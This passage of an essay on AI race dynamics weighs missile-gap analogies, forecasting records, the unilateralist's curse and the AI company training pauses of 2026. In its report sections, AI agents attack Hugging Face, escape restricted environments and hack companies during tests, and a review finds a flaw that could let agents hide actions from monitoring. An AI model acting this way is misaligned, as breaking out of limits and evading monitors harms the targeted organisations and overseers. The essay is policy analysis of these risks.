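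His main advice was to check that a rival is really sprinting. Clues would include researchers who stop publishing, the movement of computing power and government spending. Rudolf Peierls looked for the first of these in German physics journals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly advises any government-run AGI project to track chip smuggling and the electricity that Chinese data centres use, and notes evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress.

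Since 2022, however, companies have started an AI sprint without a government programme. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), investors in one data-centre venture, Stargate, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. The companies are racing each other, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart.

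Belfield's question now applies mainly to China. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China would both prefer restraint, and that each will race only if it believes the other is racing. If so, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing can make that belief true by starting to race, because the rival will respond.

Belfield also warned against secrecy, which had kept reassuring evidence about Soviet missiles from most of the people who were frightened of them. He added that access to secrets is flattering, and that people who fear losing it tend to conform. In 2026, though, secrecy at AI companies has mostly hidden alarming evidence. For example, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies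 during a test in May. Secrecy can therefore make threat estimates either too high or too low.

Finally, Belfield told experts not to give up their power easily. One reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists can decline to join race rhetoric, and can leave if the race turns out to be imaginary, as Joseph Rotblat did. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed building a hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and they kept working on the programme.

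Another reader, Christian Ruhl, thought the atomic scientists had been right to act, given what they knew, and asked what would have happened if their worst fears had been correct. Belfield agreed about the early years, but said he was more struck that the build-ups continued after the truth came out in 1944 and 1961. When challenged for picking two cases that fitted his view, he answered that he was offering a cautionary tale, not a claim about how often such mistakes happen. That scope is right, because cases chosen for their outcome can't be used to estimate a rate.

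### The missile gap as an argument about AI

Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares claims of an "AI gap" with China to the missile gap. It cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be unachievable.

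Their argument is about who is ahead, while other critics attack forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares such forecasts to prophecies of the end times, which also have a set date and a small group of believers. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that talk of imminent AGI gave the AI companies far more power than they deserved, and that the government eventually believed it and tried to take control of the technology. If he is right, people who wanted to slow AI helped speed it up, as the frightened physicists of 1939 helped bring about the atomic bomb.

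One good reply to the comparison with the missile gap is that much of the evidence about AI is open to inspection. In 1960 American analysts had never seen a deployed Soviet missile and could not rule out hundreds of them. Anyone can try a released AI model, and independent groups test many of them, so a company would struggle to fake a large advance for long. This reply is weaker for the most advanced models, which companies use internally before releasing them, and for the last steps of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that current models sometimes break out of the limits set for them, but it is little evidence that a later model could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

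The other reply is that the danger comes from the AI being built. The Soviet Union had four missiles instead of 140, so the United States was much safer than it had thought. Learning that China had no superintelligence project would not make an American one any easier to control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts loss of control among three dangers of a race, and calls it the less familiar one. For someone who fears loss of control, finding out that an alarm about a rival was false removes both a threat and a reason to hurry. The missile gap is therefore a strong argument against racing, but only a weak reason to worry less about AI.

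*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons, but accept it for military uses. Military uses are also where the historical comparison is closest and the evidence is most likely to be secret.

### A shock and a ready-made plan

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, noted that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 the advocates of regime change in Iraq were one of several factions around President Bush, and not the dominant one. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. But the attacks seemed to support the advocates' general view that rogue states were dangerous and America should use its power, and the advocates already had a plan. The public did not demand an invasion until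 the administration began to argue for it.

Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster that killed thousands of people could work the same way. If terrorists caused it by misusing AI, for example, people who worry mainly about AI taking over might gain influence. Shlegeris, who is roughly in that camp, warned that they might then choose bad policies or carry them out terribly.

One commenter, David Manheim, called for detailed plans for governing AI after a first serious disaster, and said that little good work on this existed. Another cited the State Department's planning for post-war Iraq as a warning that plans also need someone in power to use them. A third, Dylan Matthews, pointed out that a shock may help a different faction from the one the evidence favours. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with relatively little computing power, many people made good arguments that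 controls on chip exports now mattered more. Matthews thought the shock probably helped opponents of the controls, because it made the existing policy look ineffective.

At least two drastic plans already exist. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and others want governments to prohibit superintelligence. A disaster could increase support for either plan. The incidents of 2026 have been a mild test of this, since they killed nobody. They led to shutdown bills and a voluntary agreement at the White House, but so far neither plan has been adopted.

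### How AI forecasts have fared

AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares expert forecasts with results. Experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. Neither had happened when the magazine published its table.

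Recent forecasts of AI performance on tests have usually been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that the newest models had done better on its cyberattack tasks than its own trend predicted (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

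The evidence on biological weapons has been more reassuring. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, some with the AI models of the time and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, the trial's main endpoint, against nearly 7% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

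Some forecast dates for AGI have slipped. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, with human extinction as one possible ending. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reports that one of its creators later moved the date back, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, reacted angrily. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, said that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, had brought forward his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The project defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

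Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, and a median estimate is not a guarantee. But the people they advise may notice only that the predicted disaster has been postponed, and trust them less. David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost credibility this way after the spring alarm of 1973.

### The spread of forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks about two easier milestones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts transformative AI about a decade away and argues for considering a wide range of dates.

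| Forecaster | Stated in | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | About a decade away |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

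Some of the spread comes from different definitions, and Ord lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common mistakes. The rest is real disagreement. The expert panel's record of forecasting AI test results suggests its date may be too late, although an AI can pass a test long before it can do a job.

Unlike these dates, Paul Christiano's November estimate of a 10% chance of AI takeover within the next year is a forecast of catastrophe, and it is far higher than most of the panel's dates would allow. A policymaker could reasonably give some weight to this estimate and all the dates. That would favour measures that are cheap now and useful on any timeline, such as independent testing and better security, over irreversible measures that make sense only if the shortest forecast is right.

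Ord also warns against the opposite mistake, treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

### One person acting alone

When many people can each take a drastic step, the decision rests with whoever is most convinced that it is justified. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose that 20 people could each leak an AI model, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

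1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If any one of the 20 can act alone, the mistake will probably happen, even though each is 95% reliable. Requiring two of them to agree would cut the chance to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 8%.

Requiring agreement can also block a justified step. Suppose each of 20 people independently has a 30% chance of recognizing that a step is justified. There is a 99% chance that at least two will, but under a 2% chance that a majority will. Requiring a second or third opinion therefore prevents many mistakes while blocking few justified steps, whereas requiring a consensus blocks nearly every step, justified or not.

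The calculation changes if people share their errors. If all 20 rely on one forecast and it is wrong, the chance that any of them acts may be as low as 5%, but if one does, all of them may act at once. A second opinion from someone in the same close community, such as RAND's in 1959, would therefore add little.

Enough people have access to AI systems for the curse to matter. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and The Verge reported that the model's weights appeared on a public message board about a week later. Meta could not undo the leak. In 2024 the BBC reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. Neither person is known to have acted out of fear of catastrophe, but the cases show that one person with access can leak a model or disrupt its training.

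Fear of AI seems to have played a part in one violent attack. In April 2026, according to the Associated Press and other news organisations, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man they charged had been carrying a document hostile to AI and AI company executives.

Most people would condemn such an attack whatever the attacker believed about AI. It also fails the decision rule from the first section, however likely disaster is, because it would prevent almost none of the loss. Several AI companies are within months of each other, and harming one executive would not stop any of them. The attack would also make peaceful critics easier to dismiss.

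Resigning and speaking out leave the final decision to others. Rotblat left Los Alamos without sabotaging anything, and if he had been wrong, the project would have lost one physicist. Publishing evidence of danger is only partly reversible. Others can correct misleading evidence, but they cannot withdraw a technical secret or a model's weights once these are public.

### The company pauses of 2026

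Delaying a training run is among the easiest drastic measures to undo, because the company can still start the run. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. OpenAI first paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. The table compares OpenAI's next pause with the one Anthropic announced on 30 November.

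| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | No incident; a higher standard for the next generation of models |
| Scope | Training of its most capable models, and other work in which they use tools | Pretraining, the first long stage of training, of one unreleased model |
| Length | Under two weeks, ending on 1 October | At least six weeks, from November to January |
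| Condition for resuming | Tighter security and no internet access | Better security for the model's weights and better alignment |

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Earlier that year, a separate review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

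Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to areas such as alignment. Moving the staff may matter more than the six-week delay, since a delay reduces the danger only if people use the time for work such as alignment.

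These pauses are likely to end too soon, whereas emergency powers tend to last too long. General DeWitt had no reason to end the exclusion of Japanese Americans, so it outlasted the danger. A company that pauses loses money and ground to its competitors every day, and it usually decides for itself when it has done enough. An expiry date would therefore help little. It would be more useful to bar training from resuming until someone outside the company has checked that the condition for resuming is met.

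Amodei has proposed something close to this. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. He also wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

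### Is a pause the cautious choice?

If Anthropic's worry proves groundless, it will have lost six weeks and some revenue by pausing, which is trivial beside the harm of a mistaken war. A pause therefore seems cautious, but it can also create risks. Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

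Amodei described even six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which makes six weeks between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The argument may be correct, but he has an interest in it, since Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation eleven days earlier, from investors who had not put in money to fund a halt.

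Invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose that a careful company has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence before a careless rival. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company gets there first and 20% if the rival does. The total risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

Suppose the careful company pauses alone and its chance of being first falls to 65%. The pause is then worthwhile only if the extra safety work cuts the company's own risk of disaster from 10% to below about 7.7%.

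| | Careful company's own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 12% |
| Pauses alone, little progress on safety | 8% | 12.2% |
| Pauses alone, good progress on safety | 5% | 10.3% |
| Both pause, little progress on safety | 8% (rival's falls to 16%) | 9.6% |

In this example, a joint pause with modest results is better than one company pausing alone with good results. A joint pause is harder to arrange, and each company would want proof that the other had stopped. The example assumes that the paused company is more careful than its rival, which companies are likely to believe about themselves. If the rival is just as careful, being overtaken does no harm and pausing alone is clearly worthwhile.

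If chip factories keep working during a long pause in training, the first run afterwards can be much larger than the last one before it, and researchers will have had no models in between to learn from. A halt of several years would therefore need limits on chips as well, and would be much harder to reverse than a six-week delay. It would also forgo more benefits, especially if AI turns out to speed up medicine.

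Carrying on is not automatically cautious either. A pause can be dangerous if a rival is close behind, even though it is only a delay. Racing to beat a dangerous rival can also be risky, because the system being built may be dangerous too. Someone who calls either one safe overlooks the danger in the measure itself, as Kennedy did on missiles.
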